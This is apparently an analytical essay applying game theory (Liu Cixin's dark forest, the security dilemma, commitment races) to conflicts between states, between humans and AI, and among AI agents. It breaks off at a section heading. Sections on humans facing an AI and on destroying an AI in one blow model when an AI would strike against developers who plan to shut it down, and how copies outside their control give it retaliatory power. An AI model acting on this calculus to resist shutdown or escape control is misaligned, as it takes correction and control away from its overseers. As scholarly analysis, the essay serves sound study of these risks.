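# Chains of suspicion, the security dilemma and commitment races: which of their premises hold for AI conflict

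## Four explanations of why rational parties fight

The four explanations in this section describe how parties can end up in a fight they would rather have avoided. The dark forest comes from a Chinese science fiction novel, the security dilemma from the study of international relations, the Hobbesian trap from political philosophy by way of economics, and the commitment race, the newest, from people who write about artificial intelligence. In all four, the parties need not be malicious, and they are rational in the sense that they pursue their own aims sensibly on the information they have. They fight because of what they cannot find out about each other or cannot credibly promise.

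Writers on AI have drawn on all four explanations. A government may fear what a rival would do with a lead in AI. People may fear an AI system that has its own reasons to fear them. AI agents working for different owners may have to bargain with strangers. How far the explanations apply to these cases depends on their premises, which overlap but differ.

### Liu Cixin's dark forest

Liu Cixin published *The Dark Forest*, the second volume of the trilogy that begins with *The Three-Body Problem*, in Chinese in 2008. In the novel, an invasion fleet from the planet Trisolaris is about four centuries away from Earth. In the prologue (Liu 2015), Ye Wenjie, a retired astrophysicist, suggests to Luo Ji, a former astronomer who teaches sociology, that he start a new subject called "cosmic sociology" and derive it from axioms, as Euclid did with geometry. The two axioms are that survival is the primary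 need of civilization, and that civilization keeps growing and expanding while the total matter in the universe stays constant. Ye thinks distance makes the subject tractable, because a society's internal complexity isn't visible from another star and a theorist can therefore treat the whole civilization as a point.

Ye adds that Luo will need two further concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining either. Luo works them out later in the book.

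The chain of suspicion is a regress. Suppose civilization A discovers civilization B. A cannot tell whether B is benign, whether B thinks A is benign, what B thinks A thinks, and so on. The regress continues even if both civilizations are benign. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, quotes the novel's statement that one cannot "know what you think about what I think about what you're thinking about me".

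A technological explosion is a sudden leap in technology that lets a weak civilization overtake a strong one. Summaries of the novel differ on what causes it. Whitman Cobb describes a capacity for rapid change in the face of an immediate threat, while Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* describes leaps that may happen within a short time, so that a strong civilization has to regard a weak one as a possible time bomb. Threatening a weaker civilization without destroying it is the worst thing a stronger one can do if threats cause the leap, but it is no more dangerous than leaving the weaker one in peace if the leap can come at any time.

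In Liu's argument, a civilization A that has found another, B, can talk to it, ignore it or destroy it. Talking gives away A's position to a party whose intentions A cannot check. Ignoring B is also risky, because B may be harmless today but far ahead of A by the time A next gets news of it. So A must destroy B, and because every other civilization can reason the same way, each must also hide. In the passage that gives the book its title, which readers have copied into Goodreads' *The Dark Forest Quotes*, every civilization is an armed hunter creeping through the trees who must shoot any life he meets, even "a delicate infant or a tottering old man". Liu offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with room for so many civilizations shows no sign of any.

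The two axioms support much less than this. *Dark Forest Theory*, by changkun, rebuilds the argument as a formal game with computer-checked proofs. In the game, two civilizations can put survival above everything, share a finite universe and still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforces their agreements, if attacks hardly ever succeed, or if they interact often enough to punish betrayal. The axioms alone imply only some pressure towards conflict. To get the dark forest, changkun has to add five conditions: no authority above the civilizations, intentions that no signal can reveal, long delays in communication, technological explosions, and an advantage to whoever strikes first. The formal model does not use the axiom about finite matter. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the added conditions, and whether those hold is a question of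 fact about the particular parties.

Liu also describes a conflict between humans, which Zhang (2024) recounts in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival, and the Misogyny of Reactionary Rhetoric*. A single Trisolaran probe wipes out Earth's combined fleet, and five human warships escape into deep space, each with some 2,000 people on board. The crews are comrades from the same planet and can talk to each other without delay. But no ship carries enough fuel and spare parts to reach another star, and the only way to get more is to take them from the other ships. Each commander sees this and knows that the others must see it too. The commander of *Natural Selection* is seconds away from firing when a strike hits his own ship, and he dies smiling. One of the five ships survives.

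The episode is a good introduction to the subject because nobody in it is malicious, but it is a less pure example of suspicion than Liu's readers tend to assume. Suspicion explains why the battle began so quickly better than it explains why the crews fought at all. There were not enough supplies for everyone, so even if the crews had been able to read each other's minds, they would have found a real motive for attack.

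### Its three relatives

In a security dilemma, the measures that one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. John Herz named it in 1950, and the standard treatment is Robert Jervis's article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). A state that fears its neighbour buys tanks. The neighbour, which cannot know that the tanks are for defence, buys more tanks, and both end up poorer and no safer. Jervis's main contribution was to identify two conditions that determine how severe the dilemma is: how easy attacking is compared with defending, which later writers call the offense-defense balance, and whether arming for defence looks different from arming for attack. Where defence is easy and can be recognised as defence, states that want only security can have it. Liu assumes the worst case for both conditions, so his hunters cannot become secure in this way.

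The Hobbesian trap is a conflict in which each side attacks or arms only because it fears that the other will. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; "diffidence", or distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) starts from these three causes, and the trap itself concerns diffidence. Its best-known illustration comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But the burglar has a reason to fire first if he thinks that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot.

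Baliga and Sjöström give July 1914 as a historical example. Germany's war plan required defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize. When Russia mobilized, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilization was not aimed at Germany. The motives are harder to identify here than in the burglar example. Baliga and Sjöström concede that historians seldom agree on whether fear or greed drove a real war, and that the same expansion can look like the result of either.

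Unlike the other explanations, the commitment race does not require anyone to fear an attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, described it in a 2019 post, "The Commitment Races Problem". Suppose two agents have something to divide. If one can visibly and irrevocably bind itself to accept nothing less than most of it, the other must choose between a poor deal and no deal. An agent that looks only at the expected consequences of its choice (a "consequentialist", in the narrow sense used in this literature) will take the poor deal. Each agent therefore hurries to bind itself first, and both may commit to incompatible demands before either has thought the matter through.

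### Three games

Game theorists represent such situations as games, meaning tables that list what each party gets for every combination of choices. Three games cover the four explanations, and Baliga and Sjöström's model can express all three with the same parameters. Each side either strikes or holds back. If both hold back, each gets zero. A party that strikes loses c, and also gains μ if its opponent holds back. A party that holds back while the other strikes loses d. In the tables below, c is always 2, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the party choosing the row.

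In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is best for both, but attacking is best for whoever expects an attack. The name comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. With μ = 1 and d = 4:

| Stag hunt | Other holds back | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| Strike | −1, −4 | −2, −2 |

A party does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same (0 against −1), but to strike if it expects the other to strike (−2 against −4). Peace and war are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each party expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a party should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in three.

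If the gain from a surprise attack rises to μ = 3 and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects who can each get a lighter sentence by testifying against the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other holds back | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| Strike | +1, −4 | −2, −2 |

Now striking gives each party a better result whatever the other does, so two rational parties both strike and get −2 each, when they could have had 0 by holding back. Reassurance doesn't help in a single round of this game, because a party that knows its opponent will hold back also knows that its own attack would succeed.

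Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side wants the other to yield, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. It arises when a fight costs more than giving way, for instance with μ = 3 and d = 1:

| Chicken | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Stand firm | +1, −1 | −2, −2 |

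In chicken, by contrast, fear discourages conflict. A driver who expects the other to keep going does best to swerve, and Baliga and Sjöström note that uncertainty in such games can promote peace by keeping greed in check. The danger comes from commitment. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −2, and so wins. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

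The commitment race is thus a game of chicken with time added. The Hobbesian trap is a stag hunt in which each side also allows for a small chance that the other would attack anyway. Hobbes's advice to seek peace while there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war, fits the table well. Jervis worked with both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, since a state moves from the first to the second when it gains more from attacking a peaceful neighbour than from mutual peace.

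The dark forest is harder to classify. Liu's hunter shoots whatever he finds, regardless of what it is or thinks, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. But if striking is best whatever B does, A has no reason to care what B believes about A, and the chain of suspicion is irrelevant. Those beliefs can change A's decision only if A's best action depends on what B will do, which suggests a stag hunt. The formal version supports this reading, as changkun finds that once two civilizations have located each other, striking and restraint can both be stable, restraint is better for both, and striking is the safer choice only if strikes succeed often enough.

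Other parts of the trilogy have different structures, so *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses it as several games, including a survival game, a deterrence game and a first contact game. The deterrence plot is close to chicken. Luo Ji stops the invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of Trisolaris to the universe, which would doom Earth as well. The threat deters the Trisolarans only to the extent that they believe it would be carried out. They put the degree of deterrence at about 90 percent for Luo and 10 percent for his successor, Cheng Xin. They attack as soon as Cheng takes over, and she does not make the broadcast.

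### Liu and the theory of international relations

Scholars of international relations recognized neorealism in Liu's cosmic sociology. Neorealism, whose leading figure was the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, explains what states do mainly by the system they live in, rather than by their governments or beliefs. It assumes that no authority stands above states, that each wants above all to survive, and that none can be sure of the others' intentions. Zhang finds that Liu's cosmic sociology starts from the same assumptions and likewise disregards what goes on inside a civilization ("They're all identical," says Luo Ji), and refers readers to Stephen Dyson's detailed 2019 comparison of Liu with Waltz. Whitman Cobb also describes the dark forest as realism on a universal scale.

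Zhang treats the dark forest as a more extreme version of the security dilemma, in which the size of the universe raises the stakes of a mistake so high that contact itself becomes too dangerous. Other commentators equate the two. *Why Western Strategists Should Continue Reading Liu Cixin's The Dark Forest* (QOSHE, 2026) describes chains of suspicion as security dilemmas, and Callahan's *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction* (2023) places Liu's civilizations in a "zero-sum security dilemma". That phrase is almost a contradiction. In a security dilemma, fear leads to a conflict that both sides would be better off without, whereas in a zero-sum contest one side's gain is the other's loss, so they have no shared interest in peace. The neorealists don't share Liu's conclusion either. Waltz thought that mutual nuclear deterrence made for stability, and Liu's own fiction contains an example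 in the truce between Earth and Trisolaris, which have every reason to distrust each other.

In China the novel has also been read as political commentary. Zhang describes a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu about why humanity chose Cheng Xin to hold the deterrent. The most popular replies cast Earth as China and Trisolaris as the United States, and one from the official account of the Communist Youth League received more than 80,000 votes. Callahan also reads the novels as a parable of relations between the two countries, with China as the underdog. The writer Afra Wang (2025) says that "dark forest law", "chain of suspicion" and "technological explosion" have become common shorthand in Chinese boardrooms and policy circles. Whitman Cobb notes that Liu has denied that the trilogy is directly about Chinese-American relations, and Zhang warns against treating any of this as a uniquely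 Chinese outlook, because neorealism is an American theory.

The popularity of an idea can affect a stag hunt, even though it is no evidence that the idea is true. A government that believes its rival thinks like Liu's hunter has one more reason to expect an attack.

Liu would not apply the argument to conflicts on Earth. In a postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, which Discover quotes, he asks readers to build trust among the peoples of the world and to reserve their worst suspicions for whatever lives beyond the solar system. This distinction exempts states from the argument, but it is less clear whether it exempts AI systems. People build them on Earth, largely from human writing, yet they need not share human biology or aims.

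### Three pairings

"AI conflict" covers at least three different pairs of opponents, and a premise can hold for one pair and fail for another.

The first pairing is between states. Governments compete over who builds the most capable AI and what they do with it, and a strike might be sabotage, a cyberattack or a missile aimed at a data centre. States know who their rivals are. They have embassies, spies, satellites and a long record of one another's conduct. A state would also survive most attacks that a rival could make on its AI projects, and be able to retaliate.

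Humans facing an AI system are in a different position. A strike by the human side means shutting the system down, deleting it or retraining it into something else, and a strike by the AI means escaping or disabling human control. Developers can copy the system, test it in invented situations and look inside it, though they understand only part of what they find there. The system can do nothing comparable to them, but it may have read a great deal about how people behave. Liu's axiom of survival is also in doubt. States that cared little for their survival have mostly disappeared, whereas an AI system will resist shutdown only if its training, or a goal it cannot pursue once it is off, gives it a reason to.

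AI agents that face each other may act for different companies or governments, or for aims of their own, and they may be strangers or copies of the same model. One could strike by attacking the other's hardware or accounts, but much of the conflict would be over the terms of a deal, which is where commitment races arise. An agent that shows another its code, and can prove that it is running that code, lets the other inspect how it will act in a way that no government can match. The same ability would let it commit itself irrevocably faster than any person could.

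## When striking first is the better choice

With the stag hunt payoffs in the earlier example, a party should strike once it puts the chance of an attack above one in three. With other payoffs, this threshold can be so low that almost any suspicion justifies an attack, or so high that even a badly frightened party does better to wait. The threshold depends mostly on the chance that a first strike leaves the other side unable to hit back.

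### The strike threshold

In changkun's formal model of the dark forest, two parties have located each other, and each must either strike or wait. Four quantities decide which is better:

- q, the strike success, is the probability that a strike destroys its target. It is the same for both sides.
- r is the probability that the other side strikes.
- M is what a party loses if it dies.
- K is what it costs to launch a strike, whether or not the strike succeeds.

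A party that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds, so waiting has an expected cost of r·q·M. A party that strikes pays K and is in danger only if its strike fails. The target then knows who attacked, and strikes back with the same success probability q. The expected cost of striking is therefore (1 − q)·q·M + K. Striking is the better choice when r exceeds the strike threshold r*:

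r* = 1 − q + K/(q·M)

The formula comes from comparing two probabilities. A party can die only from the other side's weapon, which it faces with probability r if it waits and with probability 1 − q if it strikes, where 1 − q is the chance that its own strike fails. As long as the downsides of striking are small compared with dying, the party should choose the option with the lower probability.

| Strike success q | Threshold r* (M very large) | Chance of dying after striking first | Chance of dying after waiting, if an attack is certain |
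|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 95% |

When strikes usually fail, a party should strike first only if it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely, and even if it is certain of an attack, striking first raises its chance of survival by only four percentage points. When strikes almost always succeed, a 5% chance of being attacked is enough to make striking first the better choice.

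These numbers depend on the assumption that a striker always lands its blow first, even if the other side had also decided to attack, which is why r does not appear in the expected loss from striking. If two strikes could cross in flight, attacking would not protect against a weapon already on its way, and the threshold would be higher. The model also assumes that a strike either destroys the target or leaves its ability to retaliate fully intact, and that neither side wants anything the other has. Adding a gain from victory, like the μ of the earlier games, would lower the threshold.

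### Restraint can be stable and still be the riskier choice

The base threat, π, is the probability that an opponent is hostile, meaning that it will attack whatever one does. If π = 0.1 and q = 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. When every party that isn't hostile holds back, the chance of an attack is 0.1, which is below the threshold, so each does best to keep holding back. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, because a party that is certain it will be attacked is above the threshold.

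Now suppose that a party has no idea which of the two to expect and treats a non-hostile opponent's choice as a coin toss. The chance of an attack is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Waiting carries a 38.5% risk of death and striking a 21% risk. Striking does better under this coin-toss assumption, which makes it risk-dominant. With M large, this happens whenever q exceeds (1 − π)/2, which is 0.45 here. Restraint remains an equilibrium until q passes 1 − π, or 0.9. Between 0.45 and 0.9, peace is possible and better for both, but only if each side is confident enough that a non-hostile opponent will hold back. With q = 0.7, peace fails once either side thinks that more than about 22% of non-hostile opponents would strike.

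The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason in 1993 for treating the other side's choice as a coin toss, and changkun has verified their argument for this game in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of q. A party whose estimate is exactly on the borderline for striking can't tell whether the other's estimate is a little higher or a little lower than its own, so it sees the other's choice as a coin toss. Both sides therefore strike whenever their estimates exceed (1 − π)/2. A little uncertainty about the weapons rules out peace for q between 0.45 and 0.9, at least in a single encounter where neither side can learn from the other's past behaviour.

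The result also requires that the two sides know about each other. When changkun simulated a hundred civilizations with the same parameter values, π = 0.1 and q = 0.7, the habit of striking whatever one finds fell to 2% of civilizations or fewer in each of twelve runs. Civilizations with that habit mostly killed others that had not noticed them and posed no immediate danger, while their failed strikes provoked attacks. States that compete over AI know about each other, as do developers and the systems they run, but AI agents that meet on a network may not.

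### Why an enormous loss does not justify every strike

In the formula, a tiny risk of extinction doesn't justify shooting just because extinction is worse than anything else, though Liu's hunters seem to reason that it does. If q stays at 0.7 and a strike means a loss of 1 unit, the threshold is 0.44 when death means a loss of 10 units and 0.31 when it means a loss of 100. At a million units the threshold is 0.30, and it stays there for larger losses. A larger M makes waiting worse, but it makes a failed attack worse in the same proportion, so only the loss from using the weapon becomes negligible. An earlier version of changkun's own essay also had the effect of a large M backwards, and a revision in September 2026 corrected it.

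Liu's conclusion holds again if a target that survives cannot retaliate, either because it doesn't know who fired or because it has nothing to fire back with. A failed strike then leaves the attacker in no more danger than before, so the expected loss from striking is only (1 − q)·r·q·M + K. Striking beats waiting whenever r exceeds K/(q²·M). With q = 0.7 and a loss of a million units, a threat of about two in a million is enough, and the larger the loss, the smaller the threat needed to justify an attack. Whether "better safe than sorry" favours striking or waiting therefore depends on whether the target can retaliate. Liu's hunters shoot from hiding at prey that has not seen them, which is the case most favourable to his argument.

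A large difference in strength has a similar effect. In a second simulation, changkun let civilizations grow at different speeds and made strikes more likely to succeed the stronger the attacker was relative to its target. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of the civilizations they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, but only 1% of their equals. These attacks nearly stopped when changkun raised the attacker's loss per strike from 0.05% to 5% of the loss from extinction.

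### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, divided the first of his two conditions, the ease of attack, into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which determines how fast the two arm. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to attack or to absorb its rival's attack. This determines how dangerous a crisis is, and q measures roughly the same thing. Jervis combined the ease of attack with his other condition, whether defensive arms can be recognised as such, to get four possible worlds.

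| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive arms look like offensive ones | Doubly dangerous. Closest case: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A security dilemma, but states can often be secure together. Most periods of history |
| Defensive arms look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, with some warning. Hypothetical case: missile submarines that an enemy can find | Doubly stable. Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons |

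Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders were wrong about q. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that the attacker would win the next war too, and each army believed it could disrupt the other's mobilization by moving first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defenders an overwhelming advantage. At sea, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications would defeat an attack, so each navy prepared to defend itself at the start of the war. The same governments, with the same suspicions of each other, rushed to attack on land and waited at sea. One war can't prove that the threshold is right, but this contrast is what we would expect if it were.

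Jervis also stressed how hard it is to destroy a state. He quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England, that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does before responding, instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent from across the Channel, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, felt it had to intervene early.

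### Offense-defense theory and its critics

Later scholars built a general theory on Jervis's first condition. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) states its central claim, that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Van Evera listed ten reasons, among them that states become more secretive, negotiate less and resist each other's gains more fiercely. He used simple arithmetic to show why easy conquest also increases the advantage of moving first. Suppose that a surprise attack turns a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. That is enough for conquest if an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's forces, but not if it needs three times as many.

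Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and concluded that the balance mattered a great deal and that beliefs about it mattered even more. The political scientist James Fearon had objected that easy conquest should make states more cautious, since they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera accepted the logic but found very few leaders who had reasoned that way. The objection is also weaker if states attack out of fear rather than greed, because a state that expects to be attacked anyway still risks total defeat if it doesn't strike first.

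Critics doubt that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance, a dispute Lynn-Jones (2001) surveyed in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* Van Evera counted technology, doctrine, geography, social order and alliances as parts of the balance. Critics said that including so many factors made the balance impossible to measure, and that it brought the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy close to being true by definition. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann defined the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. They thought critics had exaggerated how hard it is to measure. Davis, Finel and colleagues challenged both versions in a published exchange of letters, *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory*. Other scholars tested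 whether the balance could explain who wins battles or how often wars occur, and found that it could not.

Lynn-Jones found many of these criticisms unpersuasive, but proposed no longer looking for a single offense-defense balance, since the balance may differ for the world, a region and a pair of states. The strike threshold requires only the balance for a pair, in the form of q, the chance that one party's attack on a particular opponent would succeed. This avoids some of the problems with defining the balance, but the parties must still guess q before they act, and states guessed badly in 1914.

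States may sometimes be better off when conquest is easy than when it is moderately difficult. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The winner of a war absorbs the loser and never needs to arm against it again. Both states do best when defence is strong, because few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. As attack becomes easier, deterrence requires more and more weapons, until war breaks out. Welfare is lowest when offensive advantage is intermediate, because additional arms then improve the odds of victory most and wars drag on. When offensive advantage is greater still, welfare rises again, because attacking first matters more than having the larger army, so states arm less and wars end quickly.

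One of Bressler and colleagues' examples is ancient China, where the Warring States fought for over two centuries before one of them conquered the rest in nine years. They warn against reading this as advice, since many wars that were meant to be quick, such as Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, lasted for years. The result also relies on averaging the winner's gains with the loser's losses, so it has little bearing on a conflict in which one side's extinction would outweigh anything the other could gain.

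### How a secure second strike removes the incentive

Jervis considered the effect of nuclear weapons equivalent to a dominant defence, even though no defence reliably stops them and they therefore seem to give the attacker an extreme advantage. An attacker can destroy the other country's cities, but it will lose its own if that country has a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike.

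To show this, the threshold formula needs two variables in place of q, which in changkun's model is both the chance that a blow kills and the chance that it prevents retaliation. Call the first k and the second s. The expected loss is then r·k·M from waiting and (1 − s)·k·M + K from striking, so the threshold for r becomes 1 − s + K/(k·M). Suppose a state is 99% certain that it can destroy its enemy's cities but has only a 2% chance of disarming the enemy, because the enemy's missiles are in submarines that it can't find. It should not strike unless it thinks an enemy attack is more than 98% likely. Since the enemy faces the same calculation, such an attack is unlikely in the first place.

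Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. *The Strategy of Conflict* notes that, when the concern is surprise attack, two large arsenals can be safer than two small ones, contrary to the usual case for disarmament. Suppose that each missile has a 10% chance of surviving a first strike, independently of the others. If a country has ten missiles, the chance that at least one survives is 65%. If it has fifty, and the attacker's arsenal has grown in proportion so that each missile still has a 10% chance, it is over 99%.

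More weapons do not always have this effect. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) found that weapons always deter when each side is sure of the other's situation, but that larger arsenals can make peace either easier or harder to sustain when the sides are unsure what to expect of each other. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), the temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because both sides fear it could turn nuclear. Removing that temptation may therefore make both sides less afraid to start smaller conflicts.

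### Hacking and the balance between states

For states competing over AI, the balance between attack and defense has changed most visibly in cyber conflict. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software before others had comparable tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding software flaws from building exploits that use them. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

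The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but they had also begun spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Other reports from the period disagree about how much changed in practice. A month after the release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a measured reaction among security professionals, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stressed that people still had to direct the models and check their work. A month was too short to tell, and the models' hacking abilities were growing fast. In November 2025, the British government's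 AI Security Institute estimated that these abilities doubled every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the new models then exceeded that pace.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more is still unsettled. A defender who finds a flaw can repair it, and a working exploit helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so the balance depends largely on how fast defenders install repairs. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such models would require much faster patching to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. Access was already spreading by June. That month, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reported a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied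 governments, including the United States and Britain, and argued that models anyone can download had made it impossible to reserve these abilities for defenders.

Even a large advantage for hackers would not give states much reason to strike first out of fear. The threshold for striking first depends on s, the chance of disarming the opponent, and breaking into a rival's networks, or even wrecking its largest data centre, leaves its missiles and its own hackers in place. For two nuclear powers, s stays close to zero unless an attack can reach the systems that control nuclear weapons or AI makes it possible to find the opponent's submarines. Either would increase the incentive to strike first more than any number of ordinary break-ins. Trager's result suggests that in the meantime cyberattacks below that level may be common because they are unlikely to end in a nuclear exchange.

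### Destroying an AI in one blow

An AI system is a program, and programs can have copies. If a coordinated strike has a 95% chance of destroying any one copy, and the copies survive or perish independently, the attacker's position worsens quickly as their number grows:

| Copies | Chance of destroying all of them | Strike threshold, if any survivor can hit back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
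| 5 | 77% | 0.23 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.99 |

The arithmetic is the same as for Schelling's missiles, but both of its assumptions are weaker for software. Copies often depend on the same data centre, cloud account or administrator's password, so one action can remove them all. A copy that survives also may not be able to retaliate. Even a hundred backups in a developer's archive give an AI no second strike until somebody loads one onto suitable hardware, and a large model needs a lot of hardware.

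Backups may still reduce an AI system's reasons for fighting. If the system cares about its continued existence and regards a stored copy as a form of survival, a backup lowers M, which raises the threshold through the term K/(k·M). An AI system has good reason to expect that its developer will eventually retire or retrain it, so r may be close to 1, and a high threshold based on poor odds of success then offers limited protection. When r equals 1, striking is the better choice if K is less than s·k·M. An AI that loses little by being switched off, or that would give up a lot by turning on its developers, has no reason to strike even when it is certain of being switched off, so lowering M with a backup can decide whether it strikes.

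The developers' calculation is different because, while a system runs only on their machines, shutting it down will almost certainly work, and a system that is off cannot retaliate. This is the case without a return strike, in which a small suspicion is enough to justify striking first. The main reason not to shut the system down is K, which here includes the value of the work it would have done. Copies outside the developers' control would make a human first strike less attractive, because they could survive it and retaliate, as a nuclear power's submarines can. Between two nuclear powers this ability is stabilizing, but here the stability would be odd, since it would begin with people losing the ability to turn the system off.

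Between AI agents, s may vary widely. An agent with many copies running on unrelated networks would be very hard to disarm. But copies of the same model share its weaknesses, and an input that disables one may disable them all. An opponent that found such an input would have a high s no matter how many copies there were.

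## How suspicion of another's suspicion grows or stops

The strike threshold is the level of fear at which attacking becomes the better choice. Liu's chain of suspicion addresses the separate question of how much fear is reasonable. His argument requires suspicion of the other side's suspicion to grow until an attack seems nearly certain, so that even a peaceful civilization must shoot. Whether it grows that far depends on how much fear it takes to make a harmless party attack.

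### A recurrence that always reaches certainty

Suppose that one civilization in ten is hostile, so that the base threat π is 0.1. When A finds B, A's first estimate of the danger is 0.1. But B may be harmless and still attack out of fear. It is tempting to reason that a harmless B is in the same position as A and will attack with the same probability, which raises the estimate to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. B can do the same sum, so A must now use 0.19 in place of 0.1, which gives 0.27, and so on. If r(n) is the estimate after n rounds, then

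r(n+1) = π + (1 − π)·r(n)

If the sequence starts at 0.1, its tenth term is 0.65, its twenty-second is above 0.9, and its limit is 1. A lower base threat slows the rise but doesn't change the limit. With π = 0.01, the sequence takes 230 terms to pass 0.9.

An earlier version of changkun's essay used this recurrence to conclude that any base threat above zero leads to certain attack, and the revision of September 2026 withdrew the claim. The algebra is correct. The mistake is to treat the danger that B faces as the probability that B will attack. A harmless party that sees a 10% chance of being attacked does not attack 10% of the time. It attacks if 10% is above its threshold, and otherwise it waits. The corrected recurrence is

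r(n+1) = π + (1 − π)·F(r(n))

where F(r) is the share of non-hostile parties whose strike threshold lies below r. With π = 0.1, the result depends entirely on where the thresholds are:

| Thresholds of non-hostile parties | r(0) | r(1) | r(2) | r(9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 (the tempting version) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| All at 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All at 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
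| 20% at 0.05, the rest at 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 25% at 0.05, the rest at 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

If all parties have a threshold of 0.3, a danger of 0.1 makes nobody strike, and the estimate stays at 0.1 however long they think about it. If they all have a threshold of 0.05, the base threat alone makes everyone strike in one step. In the last two rows, a minority is more nervous than the rest. When this minority is a fifth of the harmless parties, it raises the danger for everyone, but not enough to make the others strike. When it is a quarter, the danger passes 0.3 and everyone strikes.

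Liu's version therefore needs an unstated assumption that thresholds are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so that even the slightest fear would make some harmless civilization willing to attack. Since the threshold is roughly 1 − q, a civilization with a threshold near zero is almost sure its strike would succeed. Neither Liu's axioms nor the five conditions that changkun adds to them imply such a spread. It also fits badly with Luo Ji's remark that civilizations are all identical, because identical civilizations would have identical thresholds. Liu can still get certain attack by assuming that strikes almost never fail, but then the base threat is enough to cause the attack without the regress.

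### Two ways the chain can restart

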